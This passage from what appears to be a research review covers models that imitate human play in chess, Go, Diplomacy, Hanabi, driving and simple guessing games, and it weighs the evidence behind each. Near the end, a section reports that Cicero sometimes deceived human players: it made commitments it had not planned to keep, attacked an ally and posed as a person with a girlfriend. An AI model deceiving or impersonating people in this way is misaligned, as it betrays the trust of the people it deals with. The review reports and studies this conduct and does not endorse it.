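
Only the two rows for 2022 blitz games use the same test. Kumar puts Otter about two points ahead of Maia-2, but took Maia-2's score from the original paper instead of running Maia-2 on Otter's test positions. The two tests differ in year, in whether they include openings, and in weighting. Players rated above 2000 count for a third of Maia-2's average but an eleventh of Otter's. If every position counted equally, Maia-2's score on its own test would be about 52.8%. The openings, at least, don't explain Otter's lead, because Otter predicts them less accurately than later moves.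 Without each player's first five moves, its accuracy would rise to about 55.8%.

It is also uncertain how much the earlier moves help. In Otter, they raised accuracy from 47.61% to 52.85%, and the clock added another 2.38 points. Kumar concludes that ignoring history is the main bottleneck in models of this kind. But Otter without history is a weak baseline, since Maia-2 also has no history and scored more than five points higher on its own test. Earlier moves added about three points in Maia and 1.4 in a small version of Maia-3, so some of Otter's gain probably compensates for weaknesses elsewhere in the network. The clock's effect looks more dependable, as it was between 2.1 and 2.5 points at every rating level.

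None of these models comes close to 100% accuracy, and the noise ceiling for chess moves is far below that. Monroe and colleagues suggest that accuracy levels off at around 50% for weaker players, whose moves are simple but inconsistent. Strong players are more consistent, but their moves are harder to work out, which leaves more room for better models. Their results fit this account, since a larger network helped most with strong players and adding earlier positions helped most with weak ones.

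### Why copies differ in strength from the people they copy

A model can predict moves well and still play at the wrong level. Jacob and colleagues looked at the Lichess ratings of the Maia networks that play there as public bots. At low temperatures, the weakest networks appeared to play better than the people they copied. The strongest, trained on players rated 1900 to 1999, were rated hundreds of points lower than those players. The bots therefore covered a much narrower range of strength than the players.

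The weak copies play too well because averaging removes individual mistakes. Suppose weak players in some position find a sound move 60% of the time and otherwise make one of eight blunders, each 5% of the time. A copy that always plays its most probable move never blunders there. At a temperature of 0.5 it blunders about 5% of the time, and it reaches the human rate of 40% only at a temperature of 1. Top-1 accuracy is misleading here because always playing the sound move matches people 60% of the time, while sampling at the human frequencies matches them only 38% (0.6² + 8 × 0.05²).

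Kumar reports that Otter also predicts too few blunders, and attributes this to their rarity in the training data. Rarity alone shouldn't cause it, since cross-entropy loss is lowest when a move's predicted probability matches its true frequency, however small. A likelier reason is that a specific blunder is seldom the most probable move. The networks may also miss some signs of a coming blunder. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a separate network to predict whether a person was about to blunder. On a test where half the moves were blunders, it was right 67.7% of the time from the position alone, and 71.7% when also given the ratings, the clock and an engine's evaluation. Using the Maia networks for this task gave much worse results.

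Lowering the temperature is not enough to make a cloned network match strong players. These players work out sequences of moves before choosing, whereas the network has to approximate the result of that planning in one pass. Jacob and colleagues note that the 1900 network came close to its players' level only in bullet games, which supports this explanation because people have about a minute each in those games and little time to plan. They describe the same shortfall in Go, where programs that imitated top experts had reached only a middling expert level.

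A small loss of accuracy can make the copy much weaker than the player it imitates. If a strong player makes a losing mistake on 1% of moves, the chance of at least one in a 40-move game is 33%. If the copy does so on 3% of moves, the chance is 70%, although the two may differ on only a few moves in a hundred. Maia-3's largest accuracy gains over earlier models were on strong players, so a better network can apparently learn some of what planning contributes. However, accuracy does not show how strongly the network plays. The other remedy is to add a search that stays close to the copied policy, as Jacob and colleagues did with Maia.

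### How many games it takes to model one person

Every model so far represents a typical player at a given rating. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) instead trains a Maia network further on one person's games. The choice of starting network made little difference, so the person's own games seem to outweigh what the network had learned about a rating band. This further training improved on ordinary Maia only with about 5,000 games from the player, and with 1,000 games it made the predictions worse. Fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played 5,000 games, which would take about 1,000 hours.

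Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, reduced the requirement to about 20 games. Their method, Maia4All, has two stages:

1. They replace Maia-2's 11 rating bands with entries for many individual players, chosen evenly across skill levels because they have long records, and continue training the whole network. This makes the network more responsive to differences between people.
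2. For a new player, a second network compares the available games with those of the known players and finds the most similar ones. A weighted average of their entries becomes the new player's starting point. Further training then adjusts only that entry, which limits how much the model can overfit to a few games.

The test covered 110 players who were not in the first stage, using positions from late in the year. With 20 games from each player, accuracy rose from 51.5% for ordinary Maia-2 to 53.2%. With 500 games it was 53.7%, so the first 20 games provided most of the benefit. Skipping the first stage and training Maia-2 directly on a new player's 20 games gave only 51.9%.

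A player's style usually identifies them but helps little in predicting their next move. Given 20 games, the matching network identified the right person among 1,100 known players 89% of the time, but knowing the person improved the accuracy of next-move predictions by less than two percentage points. A rating may therefore be enough for many uses of a simulated opponent. The individual entries could still provide a range of styles at the same strength.

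### Comparing distributions instead of single moves

*Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) argues that move-matching accuracy is the wrong way to test how well a model captures a player's style. Two moves may suit a player equally well, but accuracy counts the model's prediction as wrong if the player chose the other one. Accuracy also ignores whether the model's choices resemble the player's over many games. The paper proposes comparing the distribution of the model's moves with the player's.

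The measure starts from the board before and after each move, encoded as 2,304 numbers. One network compresses these to 128 numbers, and a second technique reduces them to a point on a flat map, so that similar moves in similar positions lie near each other. The researchers divide the map into 225 cells and count how many of the player's moves and the model's moves fall in each. They compare the two sets of shares, P and Q, by the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

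JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

Unlike KL divergence, this is the same in both directions and never infinite. With base-2 logarithms, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

The researchers fitted Maia-2 to 16 leading players of the past, among them Fischer, Kasparov and Tal. Two sets of games by the same player differed by at most 0.069, and games by different players by at least 0.101, so the measure does separate individuals. It also disagreed with accuracy about which model was best:

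| Model | Top-1 accuracy | Average divergence from the player |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 set to its highest rating | 45.0% | 0.159 |
| Maia-2 fitted to the player | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| The same with search added | 26.3% | 0.101 |

The objection to accuracy is sound, but these results are weak evidence for the measure proposed to replace it. All three models always played their preferred move in each position, so the experiment did not test sampling from Maia-2's probabilities, the simplest way to restore natural variation. The paper also warns that search and compression may smooth the distributions, bringing them closer together without capturing style any better. With only 225 cells, a model can have the right share of moves in each and still often choose the wrong move for the position. The best model's average divergence from its target, 0.101, is also the same as that between the two most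 similar champions in the study.

NLL and perplexity also partly address the objection. A model that assigns a probability of 0.4 to each of two plausible moves gets the same score whichever one the player chooses. But like accuracy, these measures assess one move at a time, so they don't show whether a model would stay in character for a whole game.

### What the network represents when it plays badly

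Maia-2 plays worse when its rating input is lower, although its parameters do not change. *Playing Dumb* (2026) investigates whether a low rating removes chess knowledge from the network's internal calculations or changes how the network uses it. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues collected over a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating but finds the best move at higher ones.

They first defined 172 concepts that a program can check from the board, such as whether a piece is under threat. For each concept they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the network's internal values whether the concept is present. The probes were right about 96% of the time on average, and their accuracy hardly varied with the rating setting. Probes trained at one setting also worked at the others. The network's internal values therefore contained the information that a piece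 was in danger even when Maia-2 chose a move that ignored the danger.

Next, Jiao and colleagues retrained only the last layer, which converts internal values into moves, separately for each of 71 concepts. In the lowest rating range, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. A last layer trained only at the highest rating setting still reached 80.0% in that range, so most of the improvement did not depend on training with the low-rating values. Strengthening the internal features associated with a concept, without retraining Maia-2, raised the share to 42.7%.

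These figures apply to positions selected because Maia-2 already solves them at a high rating, and the gains did not carry over between concepts. The concepts also describe only the current board. In the original Maia-2 paper, Tang and colleagues had found that some information does vary with the rating. An engine's overall evaluation of the position was easier to read from the network at higher settings, while simple facts, such as whether the player has two bishops, were equally easy to read at every setting. The two findings can both be true if a low rating weakens the network's evaluation of which side is better but leaves its representation of the pieces intact.

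A beginner who loses a queen has often not noticed the threat. Maia-2 can make the same mistake even though its internal representations clearly encode the threat. This difference may not matter for a chess opponent, since the other player sees only the moves. It matters more for a simulated student, which is meant to model what a real student knows.

### How far these tests are from the training games

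The accuracy tests reach the first two rungs of the out-of-sample ladder. They use new games by similar players of the same game, and some of the same people probably appear in both the training and test months. Most positions after the opening are new to the model, so the tests reach the second rung, but these are ordinary positions of the kind these players usually reach. Maia4All was tested on people outside its main training set, though it first received some of their games.

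Testing Maia-2 on blitz comes closer to the third rung, a variant of the game, because the rules are the same but the time limit is shorter. Its accuracy was 52.0% on blitz, slightly below its 53.25% on rapid games, although the two test sets also differ in other ways. None of these results involves a new kind of game, and a network whose inputs are chess pieces could not play one.

These accuracy figures all measure next-choice prediction, so the models' own mistakes never build up. Some of the models have also played complete games against people. Allie played 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 opponents, and in a randomized trial on Lichess, people asked for a rematch after 41.2% of games with Maia-2 and 40.3% of games with Maia. A rematch rate shows only that people were willing to play the program again, whereas the fifth rung requires comparing whole games.

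## Planning that stays close to human play

Cloned networks play worse than the strong players they copy, partly because strong players look ahead before they choose. A program that looks ahead only to maximize reward plays well, but in ways that people don't. KL-regularized planning is a compromise in which the program maximizes reward minus a penalty for departing from an anchor policy, usually a clone.

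Studies of this method claim that an agent plays well with people and that it plays like them, and these claims need separate evidence. A high score in games against people can show that an agent plays well with them, but a simulated counterpart has to play like them.

### Expected reward minus a penalty

Suppose everyone else's behavior is fixed and one player has to choose among several actions. Let Q(a) be the expected reward from action a, and τ(a) its probability under the anchor policy. The planner looks for the policy π that maximizes

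Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ KL(π‖τ)

Without the penalty, the best policy would always take the action with the highest reward. With an enormous λ, it would simply be τ. Between these extremes, the maximum is the point where shifting a little probability from one action to another gains nothing. That requires Q(a) − λ ln[π(a)/τ(a)] to be equal for all actions, and solving for π gives

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

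The formula multiplies each action's human probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Suppose people choose A 80% of the time and B 20%, although B is worth 1 point more:

| λ | Factor in favor of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 78% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.02% |

λ has the same units as the reward. Halving every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ, so a λ of 0.1 can be a weak anchor in one game and a strong one in another. An action that the anchor policy never takes keeps a probability of zero, however much it would earn.

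Some methods reverse the order of the distributions and use KL(τ‖π), which mainly penalizes a policy for ruling out actions that people take. In the example, this hardly changes the result at λ = 10, but at λ = 0.1 the probability of A is 8% instead of 0.02%. Jacob and colleagues, who use both orders, did not find the exact form critical for their purposes. The choice could matter more for a simulated opponent, because KL(π‖τ) nearly eliminates human blunders when λ is small.

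### Tree search in chess and Go

In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, a standard planning method in strong Go programs. Before each move, the program simulates a number of continuations, 50 in their experiments. At every position along the way, it follows the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · τ(a) · √N / (n(a) + 1)

Q(a) is the average result so far of the simulations that tried move a, n(a) is the number of those simulations, N is the sum of n over all moves in that position, and c is a constant. The anchor τ is Maia's policy in chess, and in Go it is the policy of a network trained on professional games. When a simulation reaches a new position, a second network output estimates who will win from there, and the program updates Q for each move on the path. After the simulations, the program chooses a move at random, with each move's probability proportional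 to the number of simulations that tried it.

The second term is large for moves that people often play, and it shrinks as a move is simulated more often. The search therefore begins with popular moves and shifts toward those with good results. Earlier theoretical work showed that the resulting policy approximately maximizes reward minus a KL(τ‖π) penalty. For a fixed number of simulations, c sets the strength of the penalty. A very large c reproduces Maia's policy, while a c near zero gives an ordinary search for the best move.

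With the right c, search improved top-1 accuracy for every network:

| Network and the players it predicts | No search | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| Maia, rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 50.1% |
| Maia, rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

The gain in chess grew with the players' rating, and stronger players were best predicted with a smaller c. Both trends are expected if stronger players plan further ahead and notice smaller differences in value. An earlier study found that search made Maia's predictions worse, but it used a standard engine's settings, which give the anchor too little weight.

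Search had a much larger effect on strength. Versions that predicted people better than the plain clone also won more than 85% of their games against it. This suggests that search could close the gap between Maia's 1900 network and the players it copies. But Jacob and colleagues did not test their program against people, so they did not show that it reaches those players' level.

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* tests its chess model, Allie, in whole games against people, where Allie's own mistakes could build up. One version uses adaptive search, running more simulations in positions where it predicts that a person would think for longer. The researchers grouped human opponents into 200-point rating bands and measured how far Allie's playing strength was from theirs. An opponent that matched its rivals perfectly would win half its games in every band. The average error was 127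 rating points without search, 80 with ordinary tree search and 49 with adaptive search. The largest error in any band fell from 351 points to 95. The measure covers only strength, and two players of equal strength can play very differently.

### Learning how much calculation explains

Tree search assumes that people trade reward against habit at a fixed rate. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, instead learned from human games how a move's calculated value should change its predicted probability. Maia-3 supplies its 16 most probable moves, the engine Stockfish evaluates only those, and a small network computes an adjustment δ(a) for each. The final probabilities are

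π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(δ(a))

This is the earlier solution with δ(a) in place of Q(a)/λ. Before training, every δ is zero, so Matilda reproduces Maia-3 exactly. Training adjusts the small network to lower the NLL on human moves and leaves Maia-3 unchanged.

For blitz players rated above 3000, top-1 accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%, and NLL fell by 18.5%. NLL fell by 11.6% for players rated 2900 to 3000 and by 4.2% for those rated 2800 to 2900. To check whether the engine caused the improvement, Carlson trained two smaller-scale versions on identical data, one with engine evaluations and one without. The version without them improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5%. The evaluations helped most where the move Maia-3 rated most likely lost to a tactic and the human player had avoided that move.

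Matilda barely improved on Maia-3 for blitz players rated below 2800. Carlson ran the engine on blitz positions only for players rated 2800 or more, so the small network had no evaluations to use for lower-rated players. The result is therefore not evidence that calculation matters less to them.

Cheating is another concern, because an engine would help to predict players who secretly use one. Carlson removed known engine accounts and accounts that Lichess had flagged for violations, which together made up most of the unfiltered data above 3000, but some cheaters may remain. A parallel experiment in Go eases this concern. Search lowered the NLL by 1.8% for professional games from 2014–15, before programs could outplay professionals, and by 2.2% for games from 2025. It made almost no difference for strong amateurs. The Go experiment confirms that calculation helps to predict experts, but the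 effect is much smaller than in chess, so it doesn't confirm the size of the chess gain. All of these results concern predicting the next move, and none shows how Matilda would play a whole game.

### When everyone moves at once

The formula for π takes Q(a) as given, but in Diplomacy the value of an action depends on what six other players do at the same time, and their choices depend on what they expect others to do. Diplomacy is a board game set in Europe before the First World War. Seven powers compete for 34 supply centers, and a player who controls 18 wins. Each turn, all players write orders for their units, then reveal them together. A unit can support another player's unit, and it is hard to make progress without such help. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk and can show their intentions only through their moves.

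Jacob and colleagues' algorithm for such games, piKL-hedge, finds policies for all the players together. In Diplomacy, it plans one turn at a time:

1. A cloned network proposes up to 30 likely actions for each player. An action is a full set of orders, one for each unit.
2. Each player draws an action from its current policy.
3. The program calculates what every candidate action would have earned against the other players' draws, using a value network to judge the resulting board, and updates the action's average reward Q(a).
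4. It sets each player's new policy to π(a) ∝ exp{[Q(a) + λ ln τ(a)] / (κ + λ)}, where κ shrinks toward zero over time, and returns to step 2.

Once κ is negligible, the expression in step 4 equals τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ). The program averages the policies from all the rounds, and this average approaches an equilibrium of the game in which each player's payoff is the reward minus the penalty.

Jacob and colleagues also proved that the final policy stays near the anchor. After many rounds,

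KL(π‖τ) ≤ D/λ

where D is an upper bound on the player's reward. The guarantee is weak at the values of λ that work well in Diplomacy. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and λ is 0.1, the limit is 10, which would allow a player to always take an action that people take once in 22,000 times. Whether the policy is close to human play in practice is therefore a question for experiments.

If the anchor is uniform, τ(a) is the same for every action and drops out, leaving π(a) ∝ exp(Q(a)/λ). The more reward a mistake loses, the less often players make it, and they take into account that others err in the same way. Economists call this a quantal response equilibrium and fit it to choices in simple games. In the example with A and B, a uniform anchor gives A a 27% probability at λ = 1, compared with 60% for the human anchor, which represents habits that the rewards cannot explain.

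### Strength without better prediction in Diplomacy

Jacob and colleagues measured how accurately piKL-hedge predicted people's orders in 226 held-out games and how well it scored against six copies of the cloned policy. At λ = 0.1, it predicted people about as accurately as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much. With a weaker anchor, at λ = 0.001, it was less accurate than the clone but beat search without an anchor by about 6% in accuracy and 5% in score. A weak anchor can improve the score because a planner that expects purely reward-seeking opponents will misjudge opponents who play like people.

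In Diplomacy, unlike in chess and Go, planning did not clearly improve predictions over the clone at any λ. Looking one turn ahead may capture too little of how people plan. People also respond to grudges and alliances, which a value network with only the board as input would miss. The result therefore supports a narrower claim than in chess, namely that a clone can become much stronger without becoming less accurate. The opponents in these games were clones, so the score did not yet show that the program plays well with people.

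### A mixture of player types

A single λ also makes every player equally willing to depart from habit. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, replaced it with a probability distribution. In their method, DiL-piKL ("distributional lambda piKL"), each player draws a new λ in each round of planning. For most turns, the possible values were 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, with equal probability. These values can be seen as types of player, from those who mostly calculate (low λ) to those who mostly follow custom (high λ).

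A mixture of types behaves differently from a population of players who all share an intermediate λ. If half the players in the earlier example have λ = 1 and half have λ = 0.1, together they choose A about 30% of the time, as would a population in which everyone had λ = 0.45. But if B is worth 2 points more than A instead of 1, the mixed population still chooses A 18% of the time, and the uniform one only 4%. A mixture can therefore represent some people making large mistakes while others make almost none.

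The agent predicts the other players' moves using this full distribution, but chooses its own with a λ of 0.0001, almost purely for reward. Accurate predictions must account for the other players' habits, but the agent can respond well to those habits without sharing them. On the first turn, it uses higher λ values for both its predictions and its own moves, which makes its openings more varied and more like those of people.

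The program therefore contains both a model of the other players, designed to play like people, and an agent designed to play well with them. A researcher who wants a simulated counterpart should use the model of the other players rather than the agent.

### Training Diplodocus and testing it with people

One-turn planning depends on the value network, which estimates how a game will end from a given board. If its estimates are based on how clones would continue the game, they also reflect the clones' blunders and are inaccurate for positions that require precise defense. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore used self-play, in which copies of the agent chose actions by DiL-piKL with a human anchor. The value network learned from the results, and a policy network learned to propose the actions that planning had favored. Because the anchor was fixed, self-play could not drift far into conventions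 that only the agents shared.

They called the result Diplodocus and trained two versions with different types of player. For comparison, they used DORA, which learned from self-play without any human data, and BRBot, which learned the best response to six copies of the clone. Each of the four agents played 50 games, and 62 people took part in total. Every game had one agent and six people, who knew that one player was a program but not which. A player's score is the square of their number of supply centers divided by the sum of all seven players' squares, so the average score is one seventh, or 14.3%.

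| Agent | Players during training | Average score with people (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | λ of 0.01 or 0.1 | 27% ± 4% |
| Diplodocus-Low | λ of 0.0001 or 0.1 | 26% ± 4% |
| BRBot | one seeks only reward, six copy people | 23% ± 4% |
| DORA | all seek only reward | 13% ± 3% |

Diplodocus clearly plays well with people, and a human anchor seems to help a great deal. Diplodocus-High outscored DORA by 14 points, nearly three times the standard error of the difference. Its advantage over BRBot is much less certain, because the 4-point difference is smaller than its standard error of about 6. In games among programs, Diplodocus-High had a much clearer lead over BRBot, scoring 28% to BRBot's 18%. But five of the eight opponents in that test also used DiL-piKL, which probably favored Diplodocus. The error margins are also too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than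 the best people in the tournament, one of whom averaged 25% over 13 games.

The evidence that Diplodocus plays like people is more indirect. On about 630 held-out human games, Diplodocus-High's policy network kept predicting human moves with high top-1 accuracy throughout self-play, while DORA's moved away from human play. Jacob and colleagues had earlier measured DORA's accuracy at only 29.1%. These figures describe the network that proposes actions. Diplodocus then plans with a λ of 0.0001, so its moves could be considerably less human than the network's accuracy suggests.

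Three expert players also reviewed games by all four agents without knowing which was which. Each expert chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, the most humanlike and the one they would most like as an ally. They agreed on little else, with one calling Diplodocus-Low exceptional and another calling it very weak. An expert who thought it very humanlike also noticed moves stronger than a person would make.

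The experts' comments on the other agents show how a wrong model of people affects play. One expert noted that DORA did not account for vindictiveness and played as if a neighbor would stop fighting when that was sensible. The same expert said BRBot constantly offered support to every power at once, so the powers could not tell which of them it would really help.

### Anchored self-play in Hanabi and driving

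Other researchers apply the penalty during training and do no planning during play. Dizdarević and colleagues built their artificial Hanabi partners this way. They cloned players from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games, then continued training by self-play with a KL penalty toward the clone. In the three-player game, cloned players working together scored zero about 71% of the time because they could not cope with unfamiliar situations. After anchored self-play, the players scored zero in about 0.3% of games.

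With this improvement, the new players became less accurate than the clones at predicting people's moves, by 3 to 8 percentage points where the paper gives a figure. Their whole games still resembled human ones in two respects. In two-player games, they gave a hint on 45% to 48% of the turns when they could, compared with 47% for people. They also knew about as much as people do about the cards they played. These are averages from games the new players played among themselves, so they don't test how the new players respond to a person.

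The same study shows how far the two claims can come apart. It gave researchers a small set of 1,858 two-player games and scored agents both on playing with the artificial partners and on predicting people:

| Agent | Average score with humanlike partners (out of 25) | NLL on people's moves |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning (no human data) | 21.04 | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 10.82 |
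| Self-play anchored to a clone | 12.76 | 0.96 |
| Clone | 2.12 | 0.86 |

Off-belief learning, a training method designed to prevent private conventions, produced the best partner without any human data. The clone predicted people best but was the worst partner. The best response to a clone played well but predicted people far worse than uniform guessing, which has an NLL of about 3 with 20 possible actions. An agent's score with humanlike partners therefore doesn't show whether the agent itself is humanlike. Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet tested their artificial partners with people, so it is also uncertain whether people would rank the agents in the same order.

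The anchored agent in the table did much worse than the artificial partners, which used the same method with over 50 times as many human games. A small amount of human data seems to help more in driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) cloned a driving policy from 30 minutes of recordings and used it as an anchor for self-play. The reward was 1 point for reaching the destination and minus 1 for a collision or leaving the road.

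The tests placed the policies among recorded traffic from scenes kept out of training. The anchor reduced the share of trips with an at-fault collision from 2.1% to 0.7%. It also made the driving calmer. Without it, cars finished in an average of 38 time steps because the training method rewards arriving early. With it, they took 64. A realism score based on comparisons with recorded driving rose from 0.680 to 0.725, and more human data did not raise it further.

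A model trained mainly by imitation on 52 days of driving had a higher realism score (0.755) but also a higher at-fault collision rate (1.6%). However, the recorded cars could not react to the simulated one, so the test does not capture how a person might brake for a driver who pulls out too early or take advantage of one who waits too long. Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown how well these results carry over to real roads.

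### Cicero and negotiation in plain English

In ordinary Diplomacy, players talk privately before every move, and their promises are not binding. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues built Cicero for this version of the game (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, 2022). They had records of 125,261 online games, and 40,408 of these included conversations, which totaled almost 13 million messages.

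Messages affect Cicero's planning through the anchor, a cloned policy that takes them as input along with the board. A promise to retreat therefore raises the predicted probability of a retreat. Cicero then applies DiL-piKL, which lowers that probability if the other player would gain by breaking the promise. This calculation includes no separate lie detector. Like Diplodocus, Cicero uses a smaller λ to choose its own move than to predict other players' moves.

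In one example, Cicero, playing France, had offered England a truce, and its moves depended on England's reply. When England agreed, Cicero predicted with 85% probability that the English fleet would withdraw, and withdrew its own. When England sent a hostile reply, Cicero predicted an attack with about 90% probability and kept its defenses in place. When England agreed on condition that France abandon two territories, Cicero pulled back its fleet but did not move the armies, because the full deal would have left it too exposed.

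Planning also controls what Cicero writes. Before each message, Cicero selects an "intent", which is the moves it plans to make and the moves it will try to get the recipient to make. For the recipient, it considers only moves that the recipient is likely to make or would benefit from. A 2.7-billion-parameter language model then writes a message that matches the intent. To train this model, Bakhtin and colleagues had another model label each human message with the moves the message seemed to imply. Filters discard generated messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or give away too much.

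Experts judged messages written for 126 situations. They found 93% of Cicero's messages consistent with its plan and rated 37% as high-quality. For a language model without intents or information about the board, the figures were 76% and 21%.

Cicero played 40 anonymous games in an online league in 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. These results are strong evidence that it plays well with people. Bakhtin and colleagues also report that it passed as human, which is evidence that it plays like them. No message during a game suggested that anyone suspected a program, although one player voiced a suspicion afterward. But the opponents had not been told that a program was playing, and each negotiation lasted only five minutes, so they may have put odd messages down to haste.

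### What people noticed in Cicero's messages

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with people who knew they would face a program. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and Cicero in the remaining seats, and Cicero won 20.

The participants guessed throughout which opponents were programs. Their average F-score, which combines the share of programs they found with the share of their accusations that were right, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people can reliably identify Cicero. That may be too strong. Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, so if the score refers to finding the programs, a participant who accused every opponent would have scored about 0.8.

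The differences between how Cicero and people negotiated are better evidence. Before each negotiation, participants entered the moves they were planning. The researchers counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient adopted it and had not already planned it. People persuaded other people in 21.1% of their attempts, while Cicero persuaded people in 10.9%. Cicero also wrote about twice as many messages per player as people did.

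Participants also trusted Cicero less, suspecting a lie in 14.4% of its messages compared with 7.1% of other people's. They admitted to lying in about 5% of their messages to Cicero and about 2% of those to each other. They may have lied more to Cicero because they thought they were dealing with a machine, or because it was usually winning.

Cicero appears to have kept its word more often than people did. An automatic comparison of messages and moves found a broken commitment in 0.76% of its messages to people and in 1.5% of people's messages to each other. Only about half of the flagged cases were real, so both rates are rough. *AI Deception* (2023) stresses the failures, citing games in which Cicero made a commitment it had not planned to keep, attacked an ally, and posed as a person with a girlfriend. These examples show that Cicero sometimes deceived people despite training meant to make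 it honest, but they were selected, so they don't indicate how often it did. Some broken promises may have been innocent, since Cicero replans after every message and does not always tell its partners what has changed.

Conversation contributed little to Cicero's victories. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, some copies could send messages and the others could not. The best form of communication was worth 0.2 supply centers more than sending random messages from old games, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 centers. Talk might matter more with people, who respond to it differently, but Cicero's low rate of persuasion suggests that it won mainly through tactics. A negotiation agent tested against Cicero would therefore face an opponent that outplays most people on the board but is about half as effective as they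 are at influencing people through conversation.

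## Behavioral models fitted to choices in simple games

Cloning chess or Diplomacy players takes thousands of recorded games. In simple laboratory games, a formula with a handful of parameters can predict people fairly well, and researchers can sometimes fit it to a few dozen choices. The formula is a policy, so it can serve as a simulated opponent. Its parameters describe things like how many steps ahead players reason, which makes the opponent easier to understand and adjust than a neural network.

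### Reasoning a few steps ahead

In one much-studied game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Nobody should pick a number above 67, because the average cannot exceed 100. If everyone realizes this, nobody should pick one above 44, and repeating the argument leads to 0, the only equilibrium. *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) reports an experiment in which four groups of 15 to 18 people played this game. The average first guess was 36.7, and nobody picked 0.

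Level-k models explain such guesses by assuming that people stop reasoning after a few steps. A level-0 player picks at random, so these players average 50. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and picks two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1 and picks 22.2. A level-k player picks 50 × (2/3)ᵏ, ignoring the small effect of the player's own number on the average. Almost half of the guesses in Nagel's experiment were near 33 or 22, and no more than 10% corresponded to three or more steps.

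It is odd to assume that everyone else reasons exactly one step less. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, instead assume that each player expects a mixture of all the lower levels. The share of players who take k steps follows a Poisson distribution,

f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!

where τ is the average number of steps. Players know the relative sizes of the groups below them but don't realize that anyone reasons as far as they do. If τ is 1.5, a two-step player expects 40% of the others to take no steps and 60% to take one. Their average would be 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, so the two-step player picks 26.7.

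| Steps | Share of players (τ = 1.5) | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | random, average 50 | random, average 50 |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

With these shares, the average guess is 30.3 under level-k and 33.5 under the cognitive hierarchy. Guesses under the cognitive hierarchy level off because players who take more steps have more accurate beliefs about the group.

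Camerer and colleagues fitted τ to 24 sets of guesses from this game and variants of it. The estimates had a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30 but varied with the population, from 1.0 for a group of chief executives to 3.7 for game theorists. Although they chose τ to match only the average guess, the predicted and actual standard deviations correlated at 0.72. The model therefore captures some of the spread in guesses, because its players differ in how far they reason.

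Estimates from several other kinds of game were mostly between 1 and 2, so the researchers suggest using 1.5 for games without data. The model can still predict poorly after a small change in the rules. With only two players, the lower number always wins, so the model predicts that everyone who takes at least one step of reasoning will pick 0. More people pick 0 with two players than with three, but far fewer than the model predicts.

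### Adding mistakes

Above level 0, the players in both models always choose the best action given their beliefs. Quantal response models add mistakes. They use the KL-regularized planning formula with a uniform anchor policy, so with two actions, A and B, the probability of choosing A is

p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−η [EU(A) − EU(B)]))

where EU is the expected payoff and η, which equals 1/λ, measures how strongly the player responds to payoffs.

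Players in a quantal response equilibrium have correct beliefs about one another's mistakes, whereas level-k players make no mistakes but have wrong beliefs. Researchers often combine the two by letting players reason for a few steps and make mistakes at each one. Suppose two people play this game, with the row player's payoff listed first:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 17, 20 | 30, 7 |
| **B** | 34, 2 | 15, 2 |

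A one-step row player expects C and D to be equally likely, so A is worth 23.5 and B 24.5. With η = 0.1, this player picks B 52% of the time. A two-step row player works out that a one-step opponent would expect 11 from C and 4.5 from D, and so would pick C 66% of the time. That makes A worth 21.5 and B 27.5, so the two-step player picks B 65% of the time. In equilibrium, the row player always picks B.

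To simulate a population, a researcher can draw each artificial player's number of steps from the fitted distribution and keep that number fixed across games. The players then differ consistently from one another.

### A neural network as the standard for 2,416 games

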